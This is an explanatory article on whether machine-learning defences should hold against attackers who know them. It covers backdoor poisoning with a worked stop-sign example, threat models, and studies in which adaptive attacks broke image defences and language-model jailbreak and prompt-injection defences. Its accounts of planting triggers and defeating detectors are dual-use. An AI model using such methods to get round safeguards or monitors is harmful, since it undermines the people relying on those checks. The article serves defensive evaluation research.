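# Security by obscurity and security by design in evaluating machine-learning defences

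## The principle, and what poisoning and backdoor attacks are

Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows everything about it except a key, a small secret that the owner can replace. The principle comes from nineteenth-century cryptography, and cryptographers still follow it. Security by obscurity, usually a term of disapproval, is protection that depends on the attacker not knowing how a system works.

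Researchers have applied both ideas to machine learning, where a program learns its behaviour from data, so anyone who can tamper with the data can change the behaviour. How well the rule fits machine learning is disputed. A cipher has a key that is clearly separate from the rest of the system, but a filter that screens training data for tampering often has no such part. Its designers must therefore decide whether hiding the filter counts as protection, and whether to test it against attackers who have read its code.

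### From field ciphers to open design

According to *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), Auguste Kerckhoffs was a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris when cryptographers wanted above all a secure telegraph. *La cryptographie militaire* (Kerckhoffs, 1883) distinguishes a cipher for a few people who exchange letters for a while from a method that must serve an army's commanders indefinitely. Commanders in the field cannot change their conventions whenever they like, and the enemy may capture whatever they carry. Kerckhoffs therefore listed six requirements for a military system. Three are practical ones that he considered uncontroversial: the system must work over the telegraph, one person must be able to carry and operate it, and it must be easy to use. It must also be indecipherable in practice, if not mathematically. The requirement that now bears his name is that the system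 must not need secrecy and can fall into enemy hands without harm. Finally, correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it when they wish.

By "secret" Kerckhoffs meant the material part of the system, the tables, code dictionaries and mechanical devices needed to use it, rather than the key. He wrote that, even without suspecting any clerk of taking bribes, one could see that a system held by many people was at risk in every engagement that any of them joined. For that reason alone, he would have dropped the code dictionary the French army then used. He also had a precedent from Napoleon's war in Spain, when a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lerida. Kerckhoffs wanted the war ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries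 could copy.

A key may be secret, but a design should not need to be, because a key is much easier to replace. If the enemy learns the key, the correspondents can agree on a new one and the system is as secure as before, whereas replacing a design that depended on secrecy means inventing, building and distributing another, then training everyone again. Petitcolas concludes more generally that any secret is a possible point of breakage, so a system should have few secrets and its owner should be able to replace them easily. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, think that people who cite the principle often forget the part about replacement. Kerckhoffs himself warned against relying too heavily on changing keys. Some officers argued that a weak cipher was good enough as long as the key could change. He called this a deceptive advantage in a long campaign,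 because once the enemy has worked out one message, they can immediately read every further message in the same key, which may stay in use for some time.

The American mathematician Claude Shannon gave the rule its best-known short form in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), where he assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used". He defined a secrecy system as a family of reversible transformations T₁, T₂, …, Tₘ, each with a probability that the sender will choose it. The sender picks a key i and turns the message M into the cryptogram E = TᵢM. The enemy knows the transformations and their probabilities, but not i. If the family has only one transformation, there is no secrecy, because the enemy can apply its inverse to E and recover M.

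Shannon expected the objection that real codebreakers often do not know which system they face. He replied that ignorance of the design can count as part of the key. A codebreaker who is unsure whether a message is in a substitution, a transposition or a Vigenère cipher gives each a probability and works out the type along with the rest of the key. A hidden design may therefore add little security. Three candidate types roughly triple the possibilities, while a simple substitution alphabet has 26! settings, about 4 × 10²⁶. Shannon calculated that, even with that many settings, about 30 letters of intercepted English are enough, in principle, to single out one solution. He also replied that assuming the enemy knows the system is pessimistic and so safe, and that it is realistic in the long run because the system's users must expect the enemy to find it out eventually.

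Computer security adopted the rule in the 1970s. Jerome Saltzer drew five design principles from his work on Multics, an early multi-user computer system, and the following year he and Michael Schroeder expanded them into a tutorial, according to Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* (2012). *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles, including open design: "The design should not be secret." Protection should depend on the possession of keys or passwords, which are easier to guard than a design, and never on attackers' ignorance. Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, reprints the page for a university course, and it gives more reasons for open design than Kerckhoffs had. Many reviewers can examine an open mechanism without fear that the review will weaken it, a sceptical user can check that the system is good enough for the purpose,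 and nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret.

Saltzer and Schroeder recorded a lasting disagreement in a footnote on the same page. They noted that people used to military security generally accepted that a mechanism should not depend on the attacker's ignorance, but that some would still have kept the design secret, because secrecy might make a break-in harder and, above all, raise the intruder's risk of detection. That position is compatible with Kerckhoffs, who asked that a system not need secrecy. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) makes a similar distinction between obscurity as the main protection and obscurity as one measure among many. Kerckhoffs's principle is a direct warning against the first, and the paper adds that openness as a general approach does not require disclosing every detail.

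### Poisoning and backdoors

A classifier is a program that assigns labels to inputs. Training adjusts its parameters, often millions of numbers, until its outputs fit the labels on a set of examples. In a poisoning attack, someone adds or alters training data so that the trained model makes errors the attacker wants. *Wild Patterns* (2018), Biggio and Roli's survey of attacks on machine learning, describes an early case against spam filters. The attackers sent spam full of ordinary words, and the filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to block legitimate mail.

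Users soon notice that attack because their mail goes missing. A backdoor is harder to notice because it is a hidden behaviour planted in a model that otherwise acts normally. The input pattern that sets it off is called the trigger. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro (2023), in *Security and Privacy of AI*, class backdoors as a type of poisoning but stress that the aims differ, since an ordinary poisoner wants the model to perform badly, while someone who plants a backdoor wants it to perform well until the trigger appears.

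Biggio and Roli give the example of a backdoored model that reads a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Suppose a company trains a sign reader on 10,000 labelled photographs, many of them from a public collection. An attacker takes 100 photographs of stop signs in that collection, pastes a small yellow square onto each, and changes their labels from "stop" to "speed limit". The model can fit every label by learning that a red octagon means "stop" unless it carries a yellow square, in which case it means "speed limit". On the road, the model then reads a plain stop sign correctly but reads one with a yellow sticker as a speed-limit sign.

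Two numbers describe the result. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. If the company photographed 200 stop signs with yellow stickers and the model read 190 of them as speed limits, the rate would be 95%. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs nobody has tampered with, say 960 right out of 1,000, or 96%. If a model without the poison would also have scored about 96%, ordinary testing won't reveal the backdoor, because the company has no reason to test with yellow stickers. Both figures are needed to judge a defence, because one that cuts the attack success rate to 2% but lowers clean accuracy to 70% has made the sign reader useless.

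This example is a simple backdoor attack of the kind that Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, call dirty-label, because the attacker changes the labels. In a clean-label attack the labels stay correct, so a person who checks photographs against labels finds nothing wrong. The attacker can use the same trigger pattern on every image or fit a different one to each. Attackers can also plant a backdoor without touching the data, by slipping malicious code into the training software or editing a model's parameters directly. Biggio and Roli describe attackers who corrupt a ready-trained model and publish it, hoping that others will build it into their products.

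An attacker with some mathematics can do better than pasting squares by hand. Biggio and Roli write poisoning as one optimisation problem inside another. Let L be the loss, a measure of how wrong a model is, and let D_tr be the training data, D_c the attacker's additions and D_val a set of untouched examples. The attacker chooses D_c so as to

maximise L(D_val, w*), where w* is the w that minimises L(D_tr ∪ D_c, w).

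The inner problem is ordinary training, in which the company finds the parameters w* that best fit all its data, including the poison. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the poison to make the trained model as wrong as possible. An attacker who wants one particular error swaps in the labels they want and minimises the loss on those instead. In both cases, the attacker has to predict what training will do. A defence that removes suspicious images before training changes the inner problem, so an attacker who does not know about the defence optimises the poison for the wrong training process.

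Defenders can act before, during or after training. Before training, they can sanitise the data, which in the example means finding the 100 doctored photographs. Biggio and Roli explain that this is feasible because poison that looked just like the rest of the data would have no effect on the model, so defenders can search for outliers. During training, a defender who controls the procedure can choose learning methods that are less sensitive to outliers. After training, the defender may have only the finished model, and must look for signs of a backdoor inside it, try to remove the backdoor, or screen inputs as they arrive.

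Most research goes into the last of these stages. Abad and colleagues found that nearly 60% of the defences they reviewed act after training and 33% during it, while hybrids and defences that act before training are rare. They describe defending after training as a worst case, because the attack has already succeeded, and they think the field neglects the earlier stages, where a defence could do more.

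### What the attacker knows

A claim that a defence works should specify the attacker it works against, so security researchers write a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. To describe what the attacker knows, Biggio and Roli break the target into four components: the training data D, the features X (the properties of an input that the classifier uses, such as pixels or word counts), the learning algorithm f, and the trained parameters w. They write the attacker's knowledge as θ = (D, X, f, w), where each component may be the real one or a substitute. The usual white-, grey- and black-box cases follow from this list.

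| Case | Training data D | Features X | Algorithm f | Parameters w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | knows | knows | knows | knows |
| Grey-box, with surrogate data | collects similar data | knows | knows | estimates |
| Grey-box, with surrogate learner | collects similar data | knows | guesses | estimates |
| Black-box | collects similar data | knows in part | guesses | estimates |

The attacker makes up for what they don't know about the hidden system by training a surrogate model to imitate it. In the road-sign case, the attacker would take their own photographs of signs, train a sign reader on them, find the poison that best corrupts it, and count on the same poison corrupting the company's reader. If the attacker can query the company's model, they can use its answers to label the photographs. Biggio and Roli consider it trivial to extend white-box poisoning to the other cases once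 the attacker has a surrogate, but experiments are needed to determine how much of the damage carries over.

Even a black-box attacker knows something about the system. Anyone attacking a sign-recognition model, for example, knows that it takes in pixels and was trained on pictures of signs. The white-box setting is by definition the worst case, and Biggio and Roli value it because it gives an empirical upper bound on the harm that less informed attackers could do.

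The list includes the trained parameters, but a poisoner who acts before training cannot know them because they do not exist yet. For that attacker, full knowledge means being able to rehearse the training run and see the result. The list also omits the defence. A strict reading of "white-box" would count the defence as part of the algorithm, but a researcher can give the attacker every detail of the model without disclosing the filter in front of it, and still report a white-box test. Abad and colleagues recorded the attacker's knowledge of the defence separately in their review, and found that researchers almost never test against adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind. They also use "white-box" more broadly, to cover what the attacker can alter as well as what the attacker knows, so two papers that both report white-box tests may not have tested the same thing.

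### Two uses of "by design" and "by obscurity"

Policymakers use "secure by design" to mean attention to security at every stage of designing and building a product. *The Opportunity to Regulate Cybersecurity in the EU (and the World)* (2022) recommends it for European law in this sense, which is broader than any at issue here. In machine learning, "security by design" and "security by obscurity" have narrower meanings, but the phrases have two uses that many arguments conflate.

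Biggio and Roli sort measures meant to prevent future attacks into "security by design" and "security by obscurity". Security by design covers defences built for a white-box attacker, who already knows the whole system and has no need to probe it. Their examples against poisoning are data sanitisation and robust learning. Security by obscurity covers measures that hide information from grey- and black-box attackers, who do have to probe the system. One such measure is adding randomness to the model's answers. Biggio and Roli treat both categories as legitimate, but they caution that hiding information may not always help. They cite defences that concealed the gradient, the direction in which a small change to an input most affects the output. Attackers got round those defences by computing the gradient on a surrogate model.

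The other use of the phrases is as a standard for testing any type of defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to evaluating defences, bases every threat model on Kerckhoffs's principle, which assumes that the attacker has complete knowledge of the defence's inner workings. It names "security through obscurity" as the opposite. The guide allows a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker cannot extract it from the system. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) reaches much the same view, drawing on Saltzer and Schroeder. According to the paper, keeping a design closed makes attacks harder, but an attacker who adapts can get round it.

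Both uses can appear in a single paragraph. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) first groups several hiding techniques under "security by obscurity", as a kind of defence one might choose. It then notes that hiding everything about a classifier might ideally give complete security but would go against Kerckhoffs's principle.

The two uses can classify the same defence in opposite ways. Biggio and Roli's scheme places a filter that removes outliers from training data under security by design. But if its inventors have tested it only on poison made by people who didn't know about the filter, the evidence for it depends on the attacker's ignorance, and the testing standard classifies it as security by obscurity. Conversely, the scheme places a defence that randomises a model's answers under obscurity. Yet if the only thing hidden is a random seed,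 which the defender can change at will and the attacker cannot read, the defence may satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle as well as any cipher does.

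## The view that a defence must hold against an attacker who knows it

Researchers who use Kerckhoffs's principle as a testing standard accept that companies may keep some of what they deploy secret. A company may hide its filter, for example, as long as its evidence that the filter works would still be valid if the filter became known.

### Why a design makes a poor secret

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* treats it as unreasonable to assume that a defence can stay secret, even when attackers can only query the model. The guide describes no actual leaks, so the claim rests on how people build and use these systems. Inventors usually publish their defences. The engineers who run a defence must know what it does, and some will leave for other employers. Copies of the code exist wherever those engineers work. Kerckhoffs made the same argument about the French army's code dictionary.

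Publishing a defence's idea but withholding its code does not protect it much. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten published detectors. The inventors of seven had not released their code, even on request, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt those seven and defeated all ten. Missing code does slow an attacker down. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, broke another group of defences, and according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* they spent five times as long rebuilding those defences as testing them.

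Attackers can also work out a secret from a system's outputs. The guide gives the example of a defender who adds one fixed random vector to every model output. An attacker who knows roughly what the output should have been can subtract that from the actual output to recover the vector. A filter's rule is harder to recover quickly, but the attacker can still infer a little more about it from each input the filter accepts or rejects.

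Replacing a leaked design takes longer than replacing a leaked key. It takes even longer if the design is for a poisoning filter that runs before training, because the company must also screen its data again and retrain the model.

The difficulty of discovering a secret design is also hard for a defender to estimate. The owner of a 128-bit key knows there are 2¹²⁸ possibilities and can calculate how long a search would take. No similar calculation exists for a hidden design, because the search time depends on what attackers have read, whom they know and which designs they would think of first. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) lists it as a general security norm to prefer a scheme that has survived thorough testing to a secret one that may be easy to breach.

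The usual evidence for a hidden defence is a static test, which shows that existing attacks fail against it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) explain why this proves little. They give an informal "no-free-lunch theorem" that, for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it, so weak defences can pass static tests too.

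### What each test measures

Arguments about secrecy often mix up quantities that a little notation keeps apart. Let L(d, a) be the damage that attack a does to defence d, for instance the attack success rate, and let A be the set of attacks that the threat model allows. A static test takes one existing attack a₀ and reports

L(d, a₀).

An adaptive test looks for the attack that does the most damage to this particular defence, so it estimates

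W(d) = max L(d, a) over all a in A.

An attacker who does not know d has to guess. Suppose they give a probability p(d′) to each defence d′ that the company might be using. Their best choice is the attack with the highest average damage,

aₚ = the a in A that maximises Σ p(d′) L(d′, a),

and the damage it does to the real defence is L(d, aₚ). The value of secrecy is the gap between the informed attacker and the uninformed one:

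V = W(d) − L(d, aₚ).

V cannot be negative, since an informed attacker could always choose aₚ as well.

The choice of A matters because, if A is unrestricted, W(d) can be hopeless for every defence. For example, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that no detector can catch all possible backdoors unless the data can take only very few different values.

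Take the road-sign company again. It removes outliers from its training photographs, but the attacker thinks it equally likely that it checks the labels with a second model instead. With invented attack success rates, the attacker's options might look like this:

| Attack | Against the outlier filter | Against the label check | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright square, wrong labels (a₀) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
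| Faint pattern, wrong labels | 80% | 5% | 42.5% |
| Bright pattern, right labels | 5% | 80% | 42.5% |
| Faint pattern, right labels | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A static test with the bright square gives an attack success rate of 5%. An attacker who knows about the outlier filter uses the faint pattern with wrong labels and succeeds 80% of the time. An attacker who is unsure of the defence picks the last row, which has the best average, and succeeds 50% of the time. Secrecy therefore lowers the attacker's success rate by 30 percentage points. But the static test's 5% is far too low even if nobody ever discovers the filter, because an attacker who suspects any defence has no reason to use the bright square.

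The 30 points also depend on the attacker's beliefs. If the attacker thinks the outlier filter is more than 60% likely, they switch to the faint pattern with wrong labels, and the value of secrecy falls to zero even though nothing has leaked. If they wrongly think the label check is more than 60% likely, the value rises to 75 points. The company cannot observe these beliefs, so it cannot know V, but it can estimate W(d) in its own laboratory.

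### The record on test-time defences

Most of the evidence that persuaded the field concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that a trained model gets them wrong. These attacks happen at test time, after training has ended, and the attacker can usually try many alterations. (How much a poisoner gains by knowing the defence is a separate question.) For a classifier f, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* writes the worst case as

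E [ max L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with D(x, x′) < ε ],

where L is now the model's loss, x is an ordinary input with label y, x′ is the altered version, D measures how far apart the two are, and ε limits the change. The expectation E averages over inputs, but for each input the attacker gets the most harmful alteration. Testers can rarely compute this maximum exactly and have to search for it.

Carlini and Wagner ran such searches against ten detectors, which try to recognise and reject adversarial examples. They tested each detector against up to three attackers: one who did not know it existed; one who knew everything about it, including its parameters; and one who knew its type and training method but not its parameters or exact training data. They measured how much an image had to change for the attack to work, since a useful defence should at least force larger, more visible changes.

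One detector was a classifier trained with an extra class for adversarial examples. On the MNIST handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the images made by the unaware attacker. The fully informed attacker succeeded every time, and the average change to the image rose only from 2.05 to 2.26, about 10%. The partly informed attacker used a surrogate model trained on separate data and succeeded 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than an unprotected model required. The detector's protection therefore depended on the attacker not knowing it existed, since hiding only its parameters made almost no difference.

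Even against the unaware attacker, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their inventors had believed, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the original papers had. Against the informed attacker, five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. The best detector switched off random parts of the network and checked whether the answer stayed the same. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, attackers had to make changes about five times as large to evade it, though these were still too small to see. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only detector they had not completely broken.

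The following year, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading conference. All nine were said to resist a white-box attacker, though none had a mathematical proof. Such an attacker normally finds harmful inputs by following the model's gradient. Seven of the defences worked by disrupting the gradient, which stopped this method from working but did not remove the harmful inputs. Some used operations with no useful derivative, some added randomness, and some chained so many computations together that the gradient vanished or exploded.

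When a defence included a step with no usable derivative, Athalye and colleagues ran the step as normal but used a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. When a defence was random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. One of the six resized and padded each image at random. Its inventors had considered an attack across a larger range of random choices computationally impossible, but Athalye and colleagues carried it out by averaging the gradient.

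The claims of the other two defences withstood the attacks. Both used adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples as well as ordinary ones. The stronger one kept a modest 47% accuracy under attack, which shows that a defence can pass this kind of test.

By 2020 the field had largely accepted this principle. Tramèr and colleagues reported that the share of defences whose inventors had tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by the time they wrote. They then tested thirteen recent defences from the main machine-learning conferences and broke all of them. Twelve of the thirteen teams that had proposed the defences replied and confirmed the results.

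One of these defences, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. The output then jumps at the slightest change to the input, which makes the gradient useless, as the defence's inventors intended. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near each image and used the average instead. Another defence was based on the assumption that noise changes the model's answer more easily for adversarial images than for natural ones, and its inventors claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues altered images so that their internal class scores matched those of a natural image from a different class. Detection fell to 17%, and to zero once they also allowed for the noise.

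The table compares accuracy under attack in some of the original papers with accuracy after a better attack.

| Defence | Who re-tested it | Original test | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (recodes pixels as rows of ones and zeros), with adversarial training | Athalye and colleagues | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend (cleans each image with a generative model) | Athalye and colleagues | 46% | 9% |
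| Random resizing and padding | Athalye and colleagues | 32.8% | 0% |
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | Tramèr and colleagues | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training (one detector per class) | Tramèr and colleagues | 55% | 37% |

Two of these defences made models less robust. Adversarial training alone keeps about 50% accuracy under the same attack limits as thermometer encoding, so adding the encoding lowered accuracy by 20 points. K-winners-take-all removed nearly all the benefit of the adversarial training it was combined with. A designer who relied on the original tests would have used both and ended up with a weaker model.

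### Language-model defences

Defences for language models had much the same history. They mostly address jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its maker's rules, and prompt injections, in which a third party hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) broke twelve such defences. Attack success rates exceeded 90% for most of them, although rates near zero had originally been reported for the majority. For two defences that reword the prompt, the success rate rose from as low as 1% under static attacks to above 95%, and for one that trains the model to ignore injected instructions, it rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of four detection filters still let 71% of attacks through.

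One of the twelve defences, MELON, provides a direct estimate of the value of secrecy. It runs a language-model agent a second time with a hidden dummy request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions again. An automated search given no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and one given its paper and code succeeded 95% of the time. Secrecy therefore lowered the success rate by about 19 points, far less than the digit detector gained from being unknown in 2017. The difference probably comes from feedback. The unaware attacker of 2017 prepared images on an unprotected model, while the search against MELON could keep trying variations and see which ones worked.

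*Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey from the same month, found that most evaluations of defences for AI agents were still static. Papers from 2026 show a shift away from static evaluation, at least among researchers who study attacks. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls adaptive evaluation a prerequisite for credible safety claims about language models. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), every figure comes from an attacker who knows the defence, and the paper names the one defence it did not have the budget to attack this way. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports that its defence stops 94% of injected instructions in a static test, but also gives the worst result from four families of adaptive attack.

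The gap between the two kinds of test also appears outside jailbreaks and injections. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) studies membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether particular data was used to train a model. An attacker's score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect inference. Removing the most revealing tokens cut a naive attacker's score to 0.548, but an attacker who knew about the removal and measured something else scored 0.694.

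Some newer defences have done better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups by an automated attacker that learned from each response over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked the model's output before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The paper also promotes its vendor, Swept AI, so an independent repetition would be useful. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing similar controls, which sit outside the model and block an agent's forbidden actions, against an attacker who knows the policy. The field has some grounds for its present confidence in these controls if they hold against that attacker, but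 their published figures do not measure security if they fail as earlier defences did.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that attackers bypassed all eight defences tested in another study of indirect prompt injection, but adaptive tests of defences for web-browsing agents remain limited. One such defence had been tested only against text-based adaptive attacks, and another only against a single fixed instruction aimed at its guard.

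### Advice for testers

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* drew practical guidance from the early failures. A defender should first state a threat model precise enough that an experiment could disprove the claim. Athalye and colleagues give the example of claiming 90% accuracy when no pixel changes by more than 0.031 and the attacker has full white-box access. Critics must then stay within those limits. Breaking the defence with larger changes is informative but does not refute the claim.

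Athalye and colleagues reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing power, arguing that a model is no more robust if an adversarial example takes ten seconds to produce instead of one. Nasr and colleagues accept computational difficulty as real protection when it is on the scale of cryptography, but not when an attacker can overcome it with a day on a cluster of graphics processors.

After building a defence, its inventors should try as hard as they can to break it. Running well-known attacks with their default settings is not enough, because other researchers tuned those settings against older defences. According to the guide, there is no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner had included one only to show that some detectors failed even that test, and the guide says they regret not explaining this, because later papers cited them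 to support weak testing.

A test can also fail because the attack has a bug, so much of the guide consists of checks on the attack itself:

- Success should rise as the attacker may change more of the input, and reach 100% when there is no limit.
- An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one who can only send queries. If not, the defence is probably hiding its gradient.
- Doubling the number of search steps should make no real difference. If it does, the search stopped too early.
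- A newly invented attack should work on a defence that others have already broken.

The guide covers test-time attacks, but some of these checks have obvious counterparts in poisoning. For instance, a poisoner who controls every training example should nearly always get the model they want. If a tester's attack fails even with that much control, its failure against a defence is no evidence that the defence works.

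Results should reflect the best attack on each input. If one attack fools the model on half the test images and a second fools it on the other half, the model has 50% accuracy against each attack but 0% against an attacker who can choose between them for each image. The guide also recommends reporting clean accuracy and releasing the source code and trained model. It warns against following its checklist mechanically, because some useless defences would satisfy every item, while some of the strongest defences known in 2019 did not.

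### How much depends on the tester

A sceptic can reply that an adaptive test does not measure W(d) either. Testers try some set of attacks T, which is only part of A, and report the worst result they find. If T includes the old attack a₀, then

L(d, a₀) ≤ max L(d, a) over T ≤ W(d).

An adaptive test therefore gives only a lower bound on the damage an attacker can do, and a lazy or unlucky tester will make the defence look stronger than it is. When Carlini and Wagner first attacked the detector that switches off random parts of the network, it still caught 60% of their images, and they could have stopped there and judged the defence a success. Instead, they worked out that their mathematical objective was badly scaled, replaced it, and succeeded 98% of the time. Nearly all of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had already passed adaptive tests by their own inventors, who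 had often reused an attack on an earlier defence.

Even careful inventors can miss a stronger attack on their own defence. Tramèr and colleagues thought that the inventors of asymmetrical adversarial training had done everything right, and at first expected the defence to survive. It uses a separate detector for each class, and the inventors' attack tried to raise the highest score among the detectors for the wrong classes. This can leave the prediction unchanged, because all the scores may rise together. A modified attack that raised one chosen score while holding down the others cut accuracy from 55% to 37%.

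Tramèr and colleagues explained why they trusted their result of 37% accuracy, and their reasons illustrate what good evidence looks like without a proof. The defence was simple and showed no sign of a spoiled gradient. Their attack was also simple, which left less room for mistakes. Doubling the number of steps and restarting the search from ten random points lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. A cleverer attack may still exist, but this evidence makes a large further drop unlikely.

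The inequality also resolves part of the objection, because a static result is a lower bound too, and a looser one whenever the tester finds an attack better than a₀. The sceptic's point is therefore a good reason to test harder, not to return to static tests. One successful attack within the threat model proves that a defence fails, while a pass shows only that these testers, with this budget, found none. Guaranteeing that no such attack exists requires a mathematical proof, as in a certified defence.

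Uneven effort is a bigger problem when people compare defences. *RATION* (2026), which proposes an access-control system for AI agents, gave its attacker a description of the system and up to 200 runs per task. The rival defences in the same paper faced only ready-made attacks, and the paper acknowledges that its figures may understate their vulnerability. The web-agent benchmark allowed 10 rounds of search for each defence. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that reported reductions in attack success are not directly comparable across attacks, models and budgets. It recommends testing with unfamiliar attacks to see whether a defence generalises, and with adaptive attacks to see whether it has merely moved the weak spot.

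Inventors also have little incentive to break their own defences, so the 2019 guide *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* and Nasr and colleagues both recommend that they make it easy for others to try. Outsiders do not try often. The guide reported about one paper re-testing old defences for every ten proposing new ones.

Automation may change this. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues insisted that no automated tool could test defences thoroughly. The best tool at the time had only partly broken two defences that they broke completely. Five years later, automated methods carried out much of the attack on the twelve language-model defences, although humans did better on a selected subset of cases, where human attackers together succeeded 100% of the time and an automated search 69%. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures whether language models can write working attacks on published image defences by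 themselves, and describes the task as hard but not intractable for the models of early 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then. As they get better at this work, inventors will need less effort to test a defence thoroughly against adaptive attacks, and real attackers will need less effort to attack a defence that was never tested this way.

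## The view that hiding a defence adds useful protection

People who favour hiding a defence start from the fact that no deployed system is perfect. Hall, Mundahl and Park note in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that disclosure would make no difference to a perfectly secure system, but that nobody knows how to build one. Every real filter lets some attacks through, and an attacker who doesn't know how it works has to spend effort finding out which ones. Hall and colleagues concede this point, although they are critics of obscurity. A company that builds the best protection it can and then keeps the details to itself may make its weaknesses harder to find.

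CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, describes the benefit as a higher work factor, the effort an attack takes. The extra effort can deter attackers who have little to gain. An attacker who succeeds with probability p, gains B from success and spends c on the attempt has a reason to attack only if pB > c. In the road-sign example, the attacker succeeded 80% of the time knowing the filter and 50% of the time guessing. Suppose the attack costs $300 if the attacker knows the filter's design and $700 otherwise. A vandal who values success at $1,000 would attack the known filter ($800 > $300) but not the hidden one ($500 < $700). A rival company that stands to gain $1 million would attack either.

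### Obscurity as one layer

Most defenders of secrecy want it in addition to other protection. MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a catalogue of software weaknesses, takes the same position in its entry on reliance on obscurity, *CWE-656*. It accepts that obscurity can be "one small part of defense in depth", the practice of using several layers of protection, because it makes more work for the attacker. MITRE considers obscurity a significant risk when it is the primary protection, and advises designers always to ask whether knowing the code or design would be enough to break the system.

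That question depends on W(d), the damage done by an attacker who knows the defence. If the company could tolerate W(d), secrecy is a layer, and a leak removes only the extra margin. If it could not, secrecy is the main protection, whatever other measures are in place. W(d) also caps the value of secrecy, V = W(d) − L(d, aₚ), because damage cannot be negative. Hiding a filter that limits an informed attacker to an 8% success rate can gain at most 8 points, whereas hiding one that lets the same attacker succeed 80% of the time might gain far more. Secrecy can therefore add the most protection to a weak filter, whose owner would also suffer most from a leak.

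This makes it easy to rely too much on secrecy. Hall and colleagues warn of a false sense of security, and CERIAS, which is sympathetic to obscurity, thinks trouble begins when owners try to suppress news of a discovered flaw indefinitely. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) observes that vendors also have commercial reasons to favour secrecy, since it hides their flaws and protects their intellectual property.

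### Security as a game of incomplete information

Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, tried to give the case for secrecy a theoretical basis. Shannon assumed an attacker with unlimited computing power. In the 1970s Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman limited the attacker to a feasible amount of computation, and modern cryptography grew from that change. But cryptographers still assume that attackers have unlimited ingenuity and will find any feasible attack that exists. Pavlovic asks why theorists should limit the attacker's computing power but not the attacker's ability to invent programs.

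In game theory, players in a game of imperfect information know what kind of opponent they face but not the opponent's private data. In a game of incomplete information, they don't know the kind of opponent either. A poker player's cards are private data, while nerve and habits make up what game theorists call the player's type. For a cipher, the key corresponds to the cards and the algorithm to the type. Kerckhoffs's principle therefore treats codebreaking as a game of imperfect information, in which only the key is unknown. Pavlovic argues that security in general is a game of incomplete information, where each side gains by studying the other's type and obscuring its own. The attacker's probabilities p(d′) over possible defences, used to calculate V, are beliefs about the defender's type.

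Pavlovic illustrates the claim with a game played on a map. The attacker and defender each hold a territory with a border of fixed length, and they have equal forces to spread along their borders. The attacker wants to shrink the defender's territory below the area needed to store some asset. Players can see an opponent's next move only at points on a straight line between two places they hold.

A cautious defender holds a disc of territory, the shape that encloses the most land for a given length of border. The attacker surrounds the disc, sees where it is weakest and pushes there. The defender learns of each push only when the border moves, so the attacker wins. A cleverer defender gives up some land and lets the attacker advance into the gap. The attacker's forces now stand between two parts of the defender's territory, where the defender can see what they will do next. A defender who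 starts with enough land wins in the long run by repeatedly trading land for information.

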